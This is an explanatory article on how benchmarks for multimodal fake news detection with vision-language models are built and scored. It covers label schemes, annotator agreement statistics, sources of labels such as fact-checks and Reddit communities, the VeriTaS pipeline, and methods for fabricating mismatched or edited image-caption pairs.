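# Benchmarks for multimodal fake news detection with large vision-language models: how they are built and scored

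## The detection task and the parts of a benchmark

Multimodal fake news detection is the task of deciding whether an image and the text published with it give a true account of the world. The text may be a news caption, a social-media post or a one-sentence claim. The task is called "multimodal" because the detector handles more than one kind of input. A benchmark for the task consists of a set of items and a procedure for giving them to a model and scoring its answers. Each item is an image-text pair with a label that the benchmark's builders take to be correct.

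*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025), a dataset built from the articles of 22 fact-checking organisations, cites an estimate that about 80% of the online misinformation checked since 2020 combined text with images, video or audio. This gives fact-checkers a practical reason to want automated help.

The basic task has changed little in ten years. *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2016* (Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes a public competition that asked entrants to label a post fake, real or unknown, using the post itself, its image or video and some metadata. A post counted as fake if its picture did not represent the event the post referred to. The organisers left out posts that shared a false picture to debunk it or joke about it, because neither "fake" nor "real" fits them, and satire is still awkward for benchmark builders.

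Datasets differ in whether they test a model's judgment of truth or of consistency. A claim can be false even when its parts are consistent, as when a photograph of a nurse with a syringe accompanies a false claim about a vaccine. *An In-Depth Survey on Multimodal Automatic Fact-Checking Datasets* (Gallegos Carvajal, Portelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 datasets, of which 64% have labels for whether a claim is true and 41% have labels for whether the parts of the claim fit together.

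### Three ways a pair can mislead

Some benchmarks also require the model to identify what is wrong with the pair, usually by choosing among three classes. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls these textual veracity distortion, visual veracity distortion and cross-modal consistency distortion.

In a textual distortion, the text is false and the image makes it easier to believe. Liu and colleagues give the example of a post claiming that a COVID-19 vaccine causes brain damage, with a convincing picture attached.

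In a visual distortion, the text is true but someone has altered or generated the image. For example, a photograph with sharks spliced into it circulated during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. A caption reporting the storm could be accurate even though the photograph was fake.

A cross-modal distortion can occur without forgery. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, people shared a real photograph of two Vietnamese siblings as a scene from the disaster. This is an out-of-context image, a genuine picture attached to text about a different event, place or person.

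The division predates the models that benchmarks now test. One team's entry to the 2016 competition, *MediaEval 2016* (2016), listed false text, forged images and images reused for another event as separate types of hoax.

The three classes also overlap. Many of the false texts in MMFakeBench come with AI-generated pictures but are still labelled textual distortion, so the class depends on which fault the builders give priority. Other cases fit none of the classes. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) studied posts on X that had attracted corrective notes from other users, and found that images giving a slanted view of the truth were among the most common types. For example, a photograph of the one empty corner of a crowded rally is genuine and does show the rally, but it misleads viewers about the size of the crowd.

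### One pair under three labelling schemes

The siblings photograph shows how much the choice of labels matters. Suppose its caption reads "Two siblings after the earthquake in Nepal". A two-class scheme can only label the pair fake. The four-class scheme of Liu and colleagues has one class for real pairs and one for each of the three distortions. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of claims that professional organisations have checked, uses a scheme closer to what a fact-checker does. It replaces classes with scores from −1 to +1, where 0 means that there is not enough information to decide.

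| Scheme | Possible labels | Label for the siblings pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes (Boididou and colleagues) | real, fake | fake |
| Four classes (Liu and colleagues) | real, textual, visual or cross-modal distortion | cross-modal distortion |
| Fact-checker's scores (Rothermel and colleagues) | a score from −1 to +1 on each of several properties | authenticity high, contextualisation low, overall integrity low |

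An annotator rates four properties in a fixed order: media authenticity, media contextualisation (whether the claim represents the picture accurately), the veracity of the claim, and context coverage (whether the claim leaves out something crucial, even if it is true). A score below −1/3 counts as negative, and a negative score on contextualisation or veracity ends the process early. The overall score, integrity, is the lowest of the last three scores. Authenticity does not affect it directly, so a claim that presents an AI-generated picture as AI-generated can still pass.

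For the siblings pair the photograph is authentic, the contextualisation fails, and the annotator stops there.

The schemes also expose different mistakes. If a model answers "fake" because it mistakes the siblings photograph for an AI-generated image, it gets full credit under the two-class scheme and none under the four-class scheme. Under the fact-checker's scheme, it would get authenticity wrong but could still match the integrity score, which is the main target of evaluation.

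Finer classes create new disputes over labels. The caption is probably true by itself, since some pair of siblings surely lived through the earthquake. But it is false as a statement about these two children, so a benchmark builder could defend the label "textual distortion."

### What the model gets: training, prompts and evidence

Until a few years ago, a detector was a model built only for this task. *Multimodal Fusion with Recurrent Neural Networks for Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2017) describes a typical design. One network turns the words of a post and its social context into a list of numbers, the model merges these with features of the image, and a final layer outputs a verdict. Such a model has to learn about news from scratch, using thousands of labelled posts. According to *Fact or Fake* (2026), these detectors mostly measured how well image and text agree, whereas recent work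 leans towards large vision-language models and retrieved evidence.

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. An image encoder converts the picture into units that the language model can process alongside the text of the prompt. The tester writes an instruction, such as a request to say whether the news is real or fake and why, and maps the reply to a label, so there is no need to build a classifier on top of the model.

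Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, group the ways of using an LVLM by whether its parameters change. Zero-shot and few-shot testing leave the parameters unchanged. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains an instruction but no examples from the benchmark, while in few-shot testing it also includes a handful of solved examples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled items, adjusting either all its parameters or a small added module.

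Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning two detectors on MMFakeBench raised their scores there but lowered their scores on DGM4, a large set of news pairs with machine-made edits. HAMMER, a specialised detector trained on DGM4, first scored 83.2 out of 100 on DGM4 and 44.1 on MMFakeBench. After training on 1,000 examples from MMFakeBench, it scored 72.4 there and 63.2 on DGM4. FKA-Owl, a detector based on an LVLM, went from 44.6 to 76.2 on MMFakeBench and from 78.5 to 64.8 on DGM4. A good part of a fine-tuned score therefore reflects familiarity with one benchmark's particular fakes.

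Geng and colleagues fine-tuned three detectors of fake images on older fact-checked cases and tested them on newer ones, and all three improved a great deal. However, the old and new cases came from the same group of fact-checking organisations, so the result is little evidence that the gains would transfer to another collection. Research on trained detectors continues, and *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) reports more than 3,375 experiments on their design choices.

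A reliable score depends on keeping the training, validation and test sets separate. The model learns from the labels in the training set. The validation set is for choosing between versions of a system, and the test set is for measuring the chosen version. Someone who tries twenty prompts on the test set and reports the best result has tuned the system to that set. This mistake is easy to make with an LVLM because trying out prompts does not feel like training.

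The sizes of a benchmark's training, validation and test sets reflect how its builders expect it to be used. Fakeddit, a 2019 collection of Reddit posts, has 878,218 training items, 92,444 validation items, 92,444 test items and another 92,444 that were not released. MMFakeBench has 1,000 validation items, 10,000 test items and no training set, because it is meant for zero-shot use.

A benchmark's builder also decides whether the model may look anything up. The siblings photograph may contain nothing that reveals the country. A fact-checker would find where it first appeared by running a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture on the web. A model that sees only the image and caption has to rely on visible flaws, contradictions between the two, or whatever it remembers. Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, notes that the truth of an image-text claim depends on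 the statement, on whether the images are authentic, and on whether they appear in the right context.

Most datasets leave users to find their own evidence, meaning outside text or images that bear on a claim. Of the 39 datasets Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues cover, 13 pair claims with evidence. The other 26 contain only claims, though more than half of these also have truth labels.

Benchmarks that use evidence differ in where it comes from. Geng and colleagues supply up to 20 web results per image, found by reverse image search. In the competition described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), each system must find and submit its own evidence. Drchal's entry came third with one model query per claim and one reverse image search per image, so finding evidence need not be expensive.

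Web search makes a large difference to the results. Rothermel and colleagues tested models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, all later than the models' training data, and sorted each answer into compromised, uncertain or intact. Search raised the share of claims for which Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right category from 62.2% to 89.6%. GPT-5.2 rose from 42.0% to 77.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 81.4% to 90.5%. The claims include videos and plain text as well as still images, but the gain also appears in the image claims alone. Scores obtained with and without search measure different abilities, and ranking them in one list would be a mistake.

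### From social-media collections to benchmarks for LVLMs

The first widely used collections came from social media. The development data for the 2016 MediaEval competition held 15,821 tweets about 17 events, but these shared only 413 images and videos. A single picture, filed under "Syrian Boy", accounts for 1,786 of the tweets. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019) reported fewer than 500 distinct images in the Twitter data, too few to train its model, and used data from Weibo instead.

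The Weibo collection, which the 2017 fusion network also used, has 4,749 fake and 4,779 real posts with pictures from the Chinese microblogging site, dating from 2012 to 2016. Its labels came from the platform's rumour-debunking system and the Xinhua news agency. It is free of the worst duplication and became a standard test for trained detectors.

*r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019) contains 1,063,106 posts from 22 Reddit communities, about 64% of them with both text and an image. Each post has three labels, all based on the community where it appeared. The first marks the post as true or fake. The second also separates fakes whose text is true from fakes whose text is false. The third has six classes, including satire, manipulated content and "false connection", which means that the image does not support its caption. Researchers could therefore train the same network on easy and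 hard versions of the task.

LVLMs can attempt fake news detection without being trained on it, so a benchmark for them no longer needs a training set, and a few thousand well-chosen items can be enough to test them. Liu and colleagues built MMFakeBench on that premise, fabricating much of it with AI tools. It has 11,000 image-text pairs covering 12 subtypes of misinformation, and they used it to test 15 LVLMs zero-shot. Its items are more varied than those in older collections, but many never circulated as misinformation.

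Later benchmarks returned to real claims and covered more of the work fact-checkers do. Geng and colleagues' benchmark has 6,980 claims in ten languages and supports six tasks: extracting the claim from a screenshot, identifying the poster's intent, detecting a fake image, recovering a picture's original context, checking a supposed location against maps and satellite views, and giving the verdict. Rothermel and colleagues' benchmark has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, 1,000 for each quarter since the start of 2020, and they add new ones every quarter. They consider only the most recent quarter a reliable test, because models may have already learned the older claims and their verdicts.

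### The choices a builder makes

Anyone building such a benchmark has to settle roughly the following, and the earlier decisions limit the later ones.

1. Where to collect claims, and whose verdict to accept as the label. Platform moderators, professional fact-checkers and paid annotators are all in use.
2. Whether to fabricate false pairs too. Fabrication gives large numbers and certainty about what is wrong with each item, at some cost in realism.
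3. Where to find true pairs that resemble the false ones. Fact-checkers seldom write about claims that hold up: in the records Rothermel and colleagues collected, only about 0.3% did.
4. How to read a label out of a free-text answer, and which score to calculate.
5. How to divide the items between training and test, whether at random, by event or by date.
6. How to find out whether the text alone, the image alone or the writing style is enough to get the label right.
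7. Which evidence a model may read, and how to keep published verdicts out of it.
8. What to do about events that a model already met in its training, including whether to go on adding new claims.

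## Collecting real claims and assigning labels

Benchmark labels differ in who assigned them and what that person was judging. A fact-checker investigates one claim, while a Reddit moderator decides whether a post suits the forum. A benchmark builder who labels every story from a respected newspaper as true is judging only the newspaper. Labels that take less effort to assign allow larger datasets, but they are usually less closely related to whether a particular image and text mislead.

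### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Builders usually check labels by having two people label the same items separately and counting how often they agree. The raw count is hard to interpret, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the annotators agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

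Suppose two annotators label 200 items. Each calls 100 of them fake, and they agree on 178, or 89%. If their choices were unrelated, both would say "fake" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the items and both would say "real" for another 25%, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.78. VLDBench, a collection of news articles reviewed by a panel of experts, reports the same kappa for the agreement between those experts.

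The same raw agreement can produce a much lower kappa when one label dominates. If both annotators call 90% of the items fake, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.81 + 0.01), so 89% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.39. Fake news benchmarks are prone to this imbalance because most of the claims that fact-checkers write about are false. Some builders therefore use Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, however often the annotators use each one. In the example above, Randolph's kappa is 0.78. Readers who compare kappas across benchmarks need to know which version the builders used and how the labels were distributed.

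Kappa also measures only consistency. Two annotators who follow the same mistaken guideline will agree with each other and both be wrong.

### Professional fact-checks

The most direct source of labels is articles by professional fact-checkers, each of which investigates a claim and gives a verdict with reasons. Fact-checking is slow, which limits the number of articles. Fact-checkers also choose claims for their reach and potential harm, so a dataset built from their articles is not a representative sample of all claims.

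For AVerImaTeC, the dataset behind the 2026 competition on image-text claims, annotators extracted 1,297 claims from these articles by hand and made sure that each could be understood without its original context. They broke the checking of each claim into about three questions and answered them with web evidence published before the claim. Based on that evidence, they chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting/cherry-picking. The last covers both selectively true claims and claims with conflicting evidence.

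As a check, annotators redid 100 of the claims from scratch. They recovered 74.7% of the original question-and-answer pairs, and Randolph's kappa for the verdicts was 0.742. Randolph's method sets chance agreement at 25% for four labels, so this corresponds to the same verdict on about 81 of the 100 claims. Cohen's kappa could be much lower because most of the claims are refuted. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* reports that refuted claims make up 95.3% of the training set, 92.8% of the validation set and 78.1% of the test set, or about 90% overall. Two annotators who each refuted 90% of the claims would agree on about 81% by chance, which would leave Cohen's kappa near zero. The 100 claims may have been better balanced than the full dataset, but the 0.742 is not directly comparable with VLDBench's 0.78.

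Geng and colleagues scaled up the process by using GPT-4o to extract the verdict and other details, such as the date and place claimed for the picture, from each article. The articles came from 22 fact-checking organisations that work in 17 countries and belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, which holds its members to a code of principles. The team then paid two crowdworkers to check the details extracted from each article in a sample of up to 20 per organisation.

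The crowdworkers were not very reliable. The team excluded 33 of the 79 for failing more than five of 15 attention checks, and agreement between the remaining annotators ranged from a Randolph's kappa of 0.32 to 0.81, depending on the detail. The team counted a detail as wrong only if both annotators rejected it. By that rule, GPT-4o's extraction accuracy ranged from 86.2% for the claimed date to 99.3% for the verdict.

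Because agreement was so uneven, the researchers compared every label in the test set with its article themselves. Only 0.7% of the labels were wrong or partly wrong, so the crowdworkers had been rejecting correct labels. A low kappa can therefore reflect careless annotators as well as bad labels. The researchers did not correct the training and validation sets as fully, but this probably makes little difference with an error rate this low.

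### Platform rulings and Community Notes

Benchmark builders can also collect social media companies' own rulings on posts with little effort. Sina Weibo ran a service through which users reported suspicious posts and a committee ruled on them. The fake posts in the Weibo dataset are ones this committee ruled false, and the real posts are ones that Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed.

This arrangement supplied 4,749 fakes, each considered by a person, which is more than three times the total number of items in AVerImaTeC. Its main weakness is how posts were selected. A fake that fooled all its readers was never reported, so it never reached the committee, and a true post about something Xinhua did not cover could not be included. The fake and real posts were also collected in different ways, so they may differ in subject and tone as well as in truth. On politically sensitive topics,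 the labels depend on a state news agency and a company that operates under the same state's rules.

Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) collected the fake posts in *XFACTA* from X, formerly Twitter. Journalists with BBC certification had called out some of the posts, and others had a Community Note, a short correction that X users write and other users rate for helpfulness. The team saved the correction along with each post, read every entry, and kept only those with clear evidence of misinformation. This left 1,200 fakes from January 2024 to April 2025, most from after September 2024.

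Saving the corrections also let the team label the type of fault. A post can have one or more of three labels: deepfake (a generated or altered image), out-of-context image, and misleading text. The team assigned a label only if the person who flagged the post had named that fault. The labels a post has are accurate, but a missing label is only weak evidence that the fault is absent. A post labelled only "misleading text" might have a generated picture that nobody mentioned. The out-of-context label also doesn't indicate whether the text is true.

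Keeping only the clear cases reduces labeling mistakes, but it also removes the posts over which journalists or users disagreed, where a detector would be most useful. A high score on such a set is evidence of how well a detector handles fakes that people have already caught and explained.

XFACTA labels 1,200 posts as real because they come from the accounts of CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. The team picked them from a larger pool to resemble the fakes in topic and imagery.

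### Labels from the forum or the publisher

Only labelling by source has so far produced a million items without an AI annotator. Nakamura and colleagues gave each Reddit post the label of its community, a technique called distant supervision. They labelled eight of the 22 communities as true, including one for US news and one for mildly interesting photographs. They labelled the community for headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* as satire. The entire "manipulated content" class consists of comments in a community where people compete to alter each other's photographs.

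Reddit's moderators had already removed posts that broke their community's rules, and the researchers discarded any post with a score below 1, meaning that readers had voted it down. They then read ten random posts from each community and dropped the whole community if any of the ten was off-theme. They also deleted words such as "PsBattle" from the titles, because these would reveal the community and therefore the label.

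Ten posts are too small a sample to show that a community's label was right for 95% of its posts. A community with 10% off-theme posts would pass the check about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and one with 5% off-theme posts would pass about 60% of the time. The check could still remove badly mixed communities.

Two of the researchers also labelled 150 image-text pairs by hand using the six classes, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.54. They attributed this partly to posts that fit more than one class. The kappa measures how well the two researchers agreed, not how often the community's label is right. Their disagreement does limit how well the six-class labels can match both researchers' choices, because when the two chose different classes, the community's label must differ from at least one of them.

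The deeper problem is that a community's theme describes a kind of post, not whether a particular post is true. An altered photograph from the editing contest is labeled "fake" even though everybody who saw it there knew it was a joke. A picture of an odd-looking vegetable is labeled "true" because people in that community usually post their own photographs, though nobody checked this one. A detector trained on these labels learns to tell the communities apart, which is related to telling truth from falsehood but is easier.

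Some datasets label items by the reputation of the outlet that published them, just as others label posts by forum. NELA-GT-2018, a text-only set of 713,000 articles from 194 news outlets, uses ratings of the outlets as its labels. Multimodal datasets usually use this method only for their true claims. Geng and colleagues point out that many collections take image-caption pairs from reputable outlets and treat them as true claims. They warn that news pictures differ from those in real misinformation in content and resolution, and that the captions differ in style.

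If all the real items in a dataset come from four large news organisations and all the fake ones from private accounts, the publisher determines the label. A model that can recognise an agency photograph and a professionally written headline will then get every item right without assessing whether the reported events happened. The test set can't reveal this, because only false stories from the four organisations or true stories from private accounts would separate recognising the source from detecting false news. The builder's rule labels any false story from the four organisations "real", so a model that correctly called it fake would be marked wrong. The dataset contains no true stories from private accounts.

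Outside the benchmark, news organisations often publish mistakes, and ordinary people often post the first accurate pictures of a disaster. A detector that has learned to recognise publishers would fail on these cases, despite scoring very well in testing.

### Expert panels

A builder can also pay experts to judge the items directly. VLDBench is the largest attempt at this. Its builders collected 31,339 articles, each with its main picture, from 58 outlets through Google's news feeds between May 2023 and September 2024. Each article appears twice, once as text alone and once with the picture, so there are 62,678 entries. GPT-4o judged every entry three times, and the majority answer became its label. Then 22 experts spent more than 500 hours reviewing every entry along with GPT-4o's label and reasons.

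Reviewers who see a suggested answer tend to accept it, which would inflate the agreement between them. To test for this, two experts labelled 200 items without help from a model. Their labels matched the published ones 92% of the time (kappa = 0.82), which is good evidence that the experts would have reached much the same labels without GPT-4o.

Five hundred hours of review spread over 62,678 entries comes to about 29 seconds each, and the articles average 1,169 words. Few people can read that much in five times as long, so reviewers must mostly have approved or rejected the model's suggestion after a quick look.

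The share of articles labelled "likely disinformation" is 57.1%, and the outlets include the Associated Press, Reuters, the Guardian and *The Economist*. The builders' definition requires an article to contain something verifiably false or manipulated and to use it to persuade the reader. It is very hard to believe that more than half of these outlets' stories qualify. The annotators may have been reacting to slant or emotive language. If so, the high kappas show that they did so consistently, and kappa cannot detect an error that annotators share.

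### From fact-checks to scores: the VeriTaS pipeline

VeriTaS combines professional verdicts with automated processing, and it is the most fully documented example of turning a large number of published fact-checks into a labelled dataset. Rothermel and colleagues start from ClaimReview, a standard format in which fact-checkers publish a machine-readable summary of each article, with the claim, their rating and a link. Six stages turn these records into labelled claims, and a seventh rewrites some of the false claims as true ones to balance the dataset.

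| Stage | What the pipeline does | Discarded at this stage | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Review discovery | collects ClaimReview records from 2016 to March 2026 | 1,200 records whose claim is dated later than the fact-check | 398,000 |
| 2. Publisher identification | keeps recognised fact-checking organisations | 64,000 | 335,000 |
| 3. Article scraping | downloads the full article | 8,800 inaccessible, 7,300 too short | 208,000 |
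| 4. Appearance retrieval | finds the post in which the claim appeared | 105,000 with no usable post | 94,000 |
| 5. Claim normalisation | rewrites the claim so that it stands alone | 480 | 72,000 |
| 6. Verdict standardisation | turns the verdict into scores | 318 | 36,000 |

The last column falls by more than the number of discarded articles because the team already had enough data and left some reviews unprocessed from the third stage on. For example, only about 16,000 articles failed in the drop from 335,000 to 208,000, and most of the rest were never processed. The count halves at the last stage for the same reason.

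In the second stage, the team found 848 publishers and kept those that had signed up to the International Fact-Checking Network or belonged to its European counterpart. The team thus relied on these two professional bodies to decide which publishers to trust. This resembles trusting a newspaper's reputation, but the selected publishers have examined the individual claims.

The fourth stage, which retrieves the original posts, loses the most reviews. Of those that reach it, 52.8% have no post that the pipeline can download. Only 13.3% of the ClaimReview records contain the address of the original post. For the rest, GPT-5 mini searches the article for links, including links to archived copies. The pipeline keeps up to two posts for each claim and skips videos longer than five minutes or larger than 128 megabytes.

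Claims with pictures or videos are lost more often than plain text claims because they have more parts that can go missing, so the team has to favour them when it draws the final sample. It prefers media from the original post, then archived copies, which often have a lower resolution, and lastly pictures from the fact-checker's article, which may have markings on them. Posts that a platform deleted before anyone archived them cannot be recovered, and these may well include some of the most blatant fakes.

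The fifth stage rewords the claims, because the claim in a ClaimReview record may be half a sentence, begin "Social media posts claiming…", reveal the verdict, or leave out the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the claims that come with a video, and GPT-5.2 rewrites the others. Both keep the original language and use the article, the post and details such as who made the claim and when. Other models remove duplicate and irrelevant media, leaving at most four pictures or videos, and reject any claim that reveals its verdict, lacks a picture it refers to, or has more than 70 words.

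As a result, the tested model receives a tidied version of what people shared. To check whether the choice of rewriting model matters, the team regenerated 689 claims from the last quarter of 2025 with different models. The wording changed slightly but the assertions stayed the same, and the verdict scores were almost identical.

### Four models and a seven-point scale

Fact-checkers use different rating systems, with verdicts such as "half true", "legend" and "three Pinocchios". In the sixth stage of VeriTaS, four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick) therefore read the fact-check and convert it into scores for four properties (authenticity, contextualisation, veracity and context coverage). The fact-checker has already judged the claim, so the models only need to understand the article.

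Each model scores a claim on a seven-point scale from −1 to +1, and the pipeline averages the four scores. If the models choose −1, −1, −2/3 and −1/3 for the truth of a claim, the average is −0.75, which counts as negative. If the last model had chosen +1/3 instead, the highest and lowest scores would differ by more than 1, and the pipeline would discard the claim. Each model also writes a paragraph explaining its reasons, and GPT-5 mini condenses the four paragraphs into one.

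The team tested the result against human judgment in two rounds. In the first, 12 annotators with at least graduate-level education in computer science made 372 assessments in nine languages. The team recruited 46 people for the second round through the crowdworking site Prolific and required them to answer all ten screening questions correctly. After a further review of their work, 24 remained, and they made another 444 assessments. At least two people who spoke the claim's language well read the original article and went through the same steps as the models.

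On the 204 claims in the final comparison, the annotators and the pipeline put the overall score in the same category (compromised, uncertain or intact) 97.5% of the time, disagreeing on about five claims. They chose the same point on the seven-point scale 69.1% of the time. The annotators reported a quality problem in about 5.1% of claims, most often a missing picture or video.

These results are strong, but they test something narrower than whether the labels are accurate. The annotators judged from the fact-checker's article, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake by the fact-checker. The team also dropped assessments in which the annotators' scores differed by more than one point, which removes claims that people find hard.

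Combining four models has little benefit over using one, beyond making large errors slightly rarer. Each model alone disagreed with the human category on six to nine of 207 claims, while the ensemble disagreed on five. On the seven-point scale, Gemini and Claude alone each matched the human ratings more often than the ensemble did, although the single-model test used slightly different versions of both. Discarding claims on which the models disagreed hardly changed the figures.

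GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, which helped write the VeriTaS labels, are also tested on the benchmark. This might give them an advantage, but there is little sign of one. Without web search, they had the lowest three-category accuracy of the eight models on claims from early 2026.

Automation makes the labels cheap. The 25,000 claims cost about $16,500 in fees, or 66 cents each, plus the computing time to run Llama. Because the verdicts come from professionals, this method probably gives the best accuracy for the money among the methods here, but it depends on fact-checkers continuing to publish. The dataset also reflects their uneven coverage, with 24.8% of the claims coming from the French news agency AFP and 39% in English.

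### What each label scheme loses

After finding a source of verdicts, benchmark builders must also choose a label format. Using two classes, four verdicts or separate scores changes how they label difficult cases.

| Case | Two classes | Four verdicts (AVerImaTeC) | Separate scores (Rothermel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine photograph of the one empty corner at a full rally, with the caption "Empty seats at tonight's rally" | true or false, as the builder prefers | conflicting/cherry-picking | truth of the claim positive, context coverage negative, overall negative |
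| A claim that the available evidence cannot settle | no suitable label | not enough evidence | truth of the claim near 0, overall near 0 |
| An AI-generated picture whose caption admits that it is AI-generated | true, or fake if the builder is judging the picture | supported | authenticity negative, overall positive |

Two classes are easy to score and compare, but the builder has to force every half-true claim into one of them or leave it out. The classes also mean different things in different benchmarks. In Geng and colleagues' dataset, "false" means that a fact-checker found the claim to be false. In VLDBench, a false statement that the article does not use to persuade anyone counts as "unlikely disinformation". A model that gave such an article the same verdict on both benchmarks could therefore be right on one and wrong on the other.

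A four-verdict scheme allows for half-truths and open questions, but few claims receive those labels. AVerImaTeC's test set of 352 claims has about 21 labelled "not enough evidence" and seven labelled "conflicting/cherry-picking". With seven claims under the last label, one more correct answer raises a model's accuracy on that class by 14 percentage points. The training set has about six such claims, too few for a model to learn what the builders mean by the label. A single verdict also doesn't show the reason for it, since "refuted" covers a forged picture, a genuine picture with the wrong caption, and a false statement beside an irrelevant picture.

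The label "not enough evidence" depends on the search for evidence as well as on the claim. A fact-checker may settle a claim by calling a witness or an expert, and this kind of consultation contributed to the fact-checks of 16.8% of AVerImaTeC's test claims. An annotator who looks only for written evidence from before the claim date could reasonably label the same claim "not enough evidence". The right label can also change when new evidence appears, even though the claim's text and image stay the same.

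Separate scores keep the reasons apart, and a score near zero can record doubt. However, the numbers in the VeriTaS scheme express confidence, so a half-true claim does not belong in the middle of the scale. If a post gives the right death toll for a flood but the wrong town, the annotator has to decide whether the claim as a whole is true or false and then rate how certain that decision is. Averaging also loses information. Two models at +1/3 and two at −1/3 average to zero, as do four models that all chose "not enough information", though only the first group disagrees.

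VeriTaS uses the intermediate labels almost as rarely as AVerImaTeC does. Of its 25,000 claims, 94 have an overall score in the uncertain range, and 192 fail on missing context. Fact-checkers seldom publish articles about claims they could not resolve, so a dataset built from their articles will contain few such claims, whatever labelling scheme it uses. A benchmark like this can measure how well a model separates true claims from false ones, but it has very few examples for testing whether the model recognises when it should not decide.

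Because the scheme stops early at a serious fault, researchers cannot use the data to count how many posts have both a misused picture and false text. XFACTA's labels can record both if someone pointed both out.

Authenticity is the hardest property to label. In the human comparison, people and the pipeline agreed on the authenticity category only 72.8% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the truth of the claim. Rothermel and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to cases that their definitions do not settle. For example, a staged scene is a genuine recording of something that never happened, and a screenshot of a web page is authentic as a screenshot even if the picture on the page is fake. Illustrations cause a related problem for contextualisation. When a picture is only loosely connected to the claim, the right answer is "not enough information", but the models sometimes judged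 the text instead and marked the picture as misused.

Benchmarks also differ on how to label satire. Nakamura and colleagues give it its own class, but their two-class labels count it as fake. Rothermel and colleagues' scheme usually labels it compromised, though they accept that one could call it intact because its author meant it as a joke. To settle this, a benchmark builder would have to label the author's intent, and many posts contain no evidence of it.

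## Fabricating false image-text pairs

Real misinformation is hard to collect in quantity, and Xiao and colleagues observe that real-world datasets tend to be either small or noisily labelled. Many benchmark builders therefore make false items themselves. AVerImaTeC has only 1,297 claims, whereas Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) automatically assembled about 988,000 distinct image-caption pairs for *NewsCLIPpings*. Matching 400,000 captions with different photographs took one to two hours on eight GPUs.

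Fabrication also lets builders label items without asking a fact-checker, because they know a pair is mismatched when they replace a newspaper photograph with another and keep the caption. They can choose how many items have each kind of fault. Luo and colleagues also wanted to know whether software could produce convincing out-of-context images, since propagandists could use the same method.

### Re-pairing genuine photographs and captions

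The simplest way to make an out-of-context image is to pair a caption with a photograph that belongs to a different caption. MAIM, a 2017 dataset, did this at random, but random mismatches are too easy to spot. Luo and colleagues showed this with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that are close together when the picture fits the sentence. They gave CLIP a news caption, its original photograph and four random news photographs. CLIP chose the right photograph 97% of the time without any special training on news.

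They therefore searched for wrong photographs that fit. Their material was VisualNews, a corpus of captioned photographs from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. For each caption they looked for a substitute photograph in one of four ways:

- **Semantic match, caption to image.** CLIP finds the photograph whose content best fits the caption. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, it found a flood in New York.
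- **Semantic match, caption to caption.** CLIP finds the most similar caption and takes its photograph. The same Fukushima caption led to a picture of the president of a Japanese company.
- **Person match.** The substitute shows the person named in the caption on a different occasion. To find one, the software picks the caption that mentions the same person but otherwise resembles the original least.
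- **Scene match.** A network that recognises types of place finds a similar setting. For Fukushima it found a highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile.

Several rules reduce the risk of accidentally pairing a caption with a photograph that fits it. The two photographs must be at least 30 days apart, and their captions must not share a named person, place or organisation, except in person matching, which requires a shared person. Person matching also needs the most filtering. The picture must contain a person, its setting must differ enough from the original's, and the software discards captions generic enough to suit any portrait.

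Luo and colleagues then used CLIP to remove the weakest fakes. They compared how well each caption matched its own photograph and its substitute, and dropped items until half of the substitutes matched at least as well as the originals, so CLIP alone would choose the original only 50% of the time. Every caption appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so the label cannot be predicted from the text alone. The version that mixes the four methods equally has 85,360 pairs.

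A "false" label guarantees only that the newspaper printed a different photograph with that caption, not that the new pair would mislead anyone. A picture of the named politician at a different event may look just like the file photographs that newspapers routinely print. Luo and colleagues asked five crowdworkers to judge each of 200 pairs without using a search engine. The workers correctly judged 96% of the true pairs but only 35% of the false ones. However, they were asked whether the image *could* belong to the caption, and for a good substitute the reasonable answer is often yes. All five workers were wrong about 31 of the 100 false pairs. Luo and colleagues estimated that someone who recognised the people and the context could settle two-thirds of these, so about ten of the 100 false pairs may have no visible sign of falsehood.

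### Editing words and image regions

Another method keeps the original pair together and alters a detail. DGM4 (2023) has about 230,000 news pairs, of which 77,000 are unaltered and 152,000 have small edits to the image, the text or both. The image edits change faces, and some of the text edits replace a sentiment word with its opposite, so "a warm welcome" might become "a cold welcome". The dataset records where each edit is, so testers can check whether a detector finds the edit as well as whether it labels the pair fake.

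The same editing rule can produce different kinds of error. Liu and colleagues took edited captions from DGM4 as examples of text-image mismatch, but found that the edits had made some of them factually false. They removed those captions because they belonged under textual distortion.

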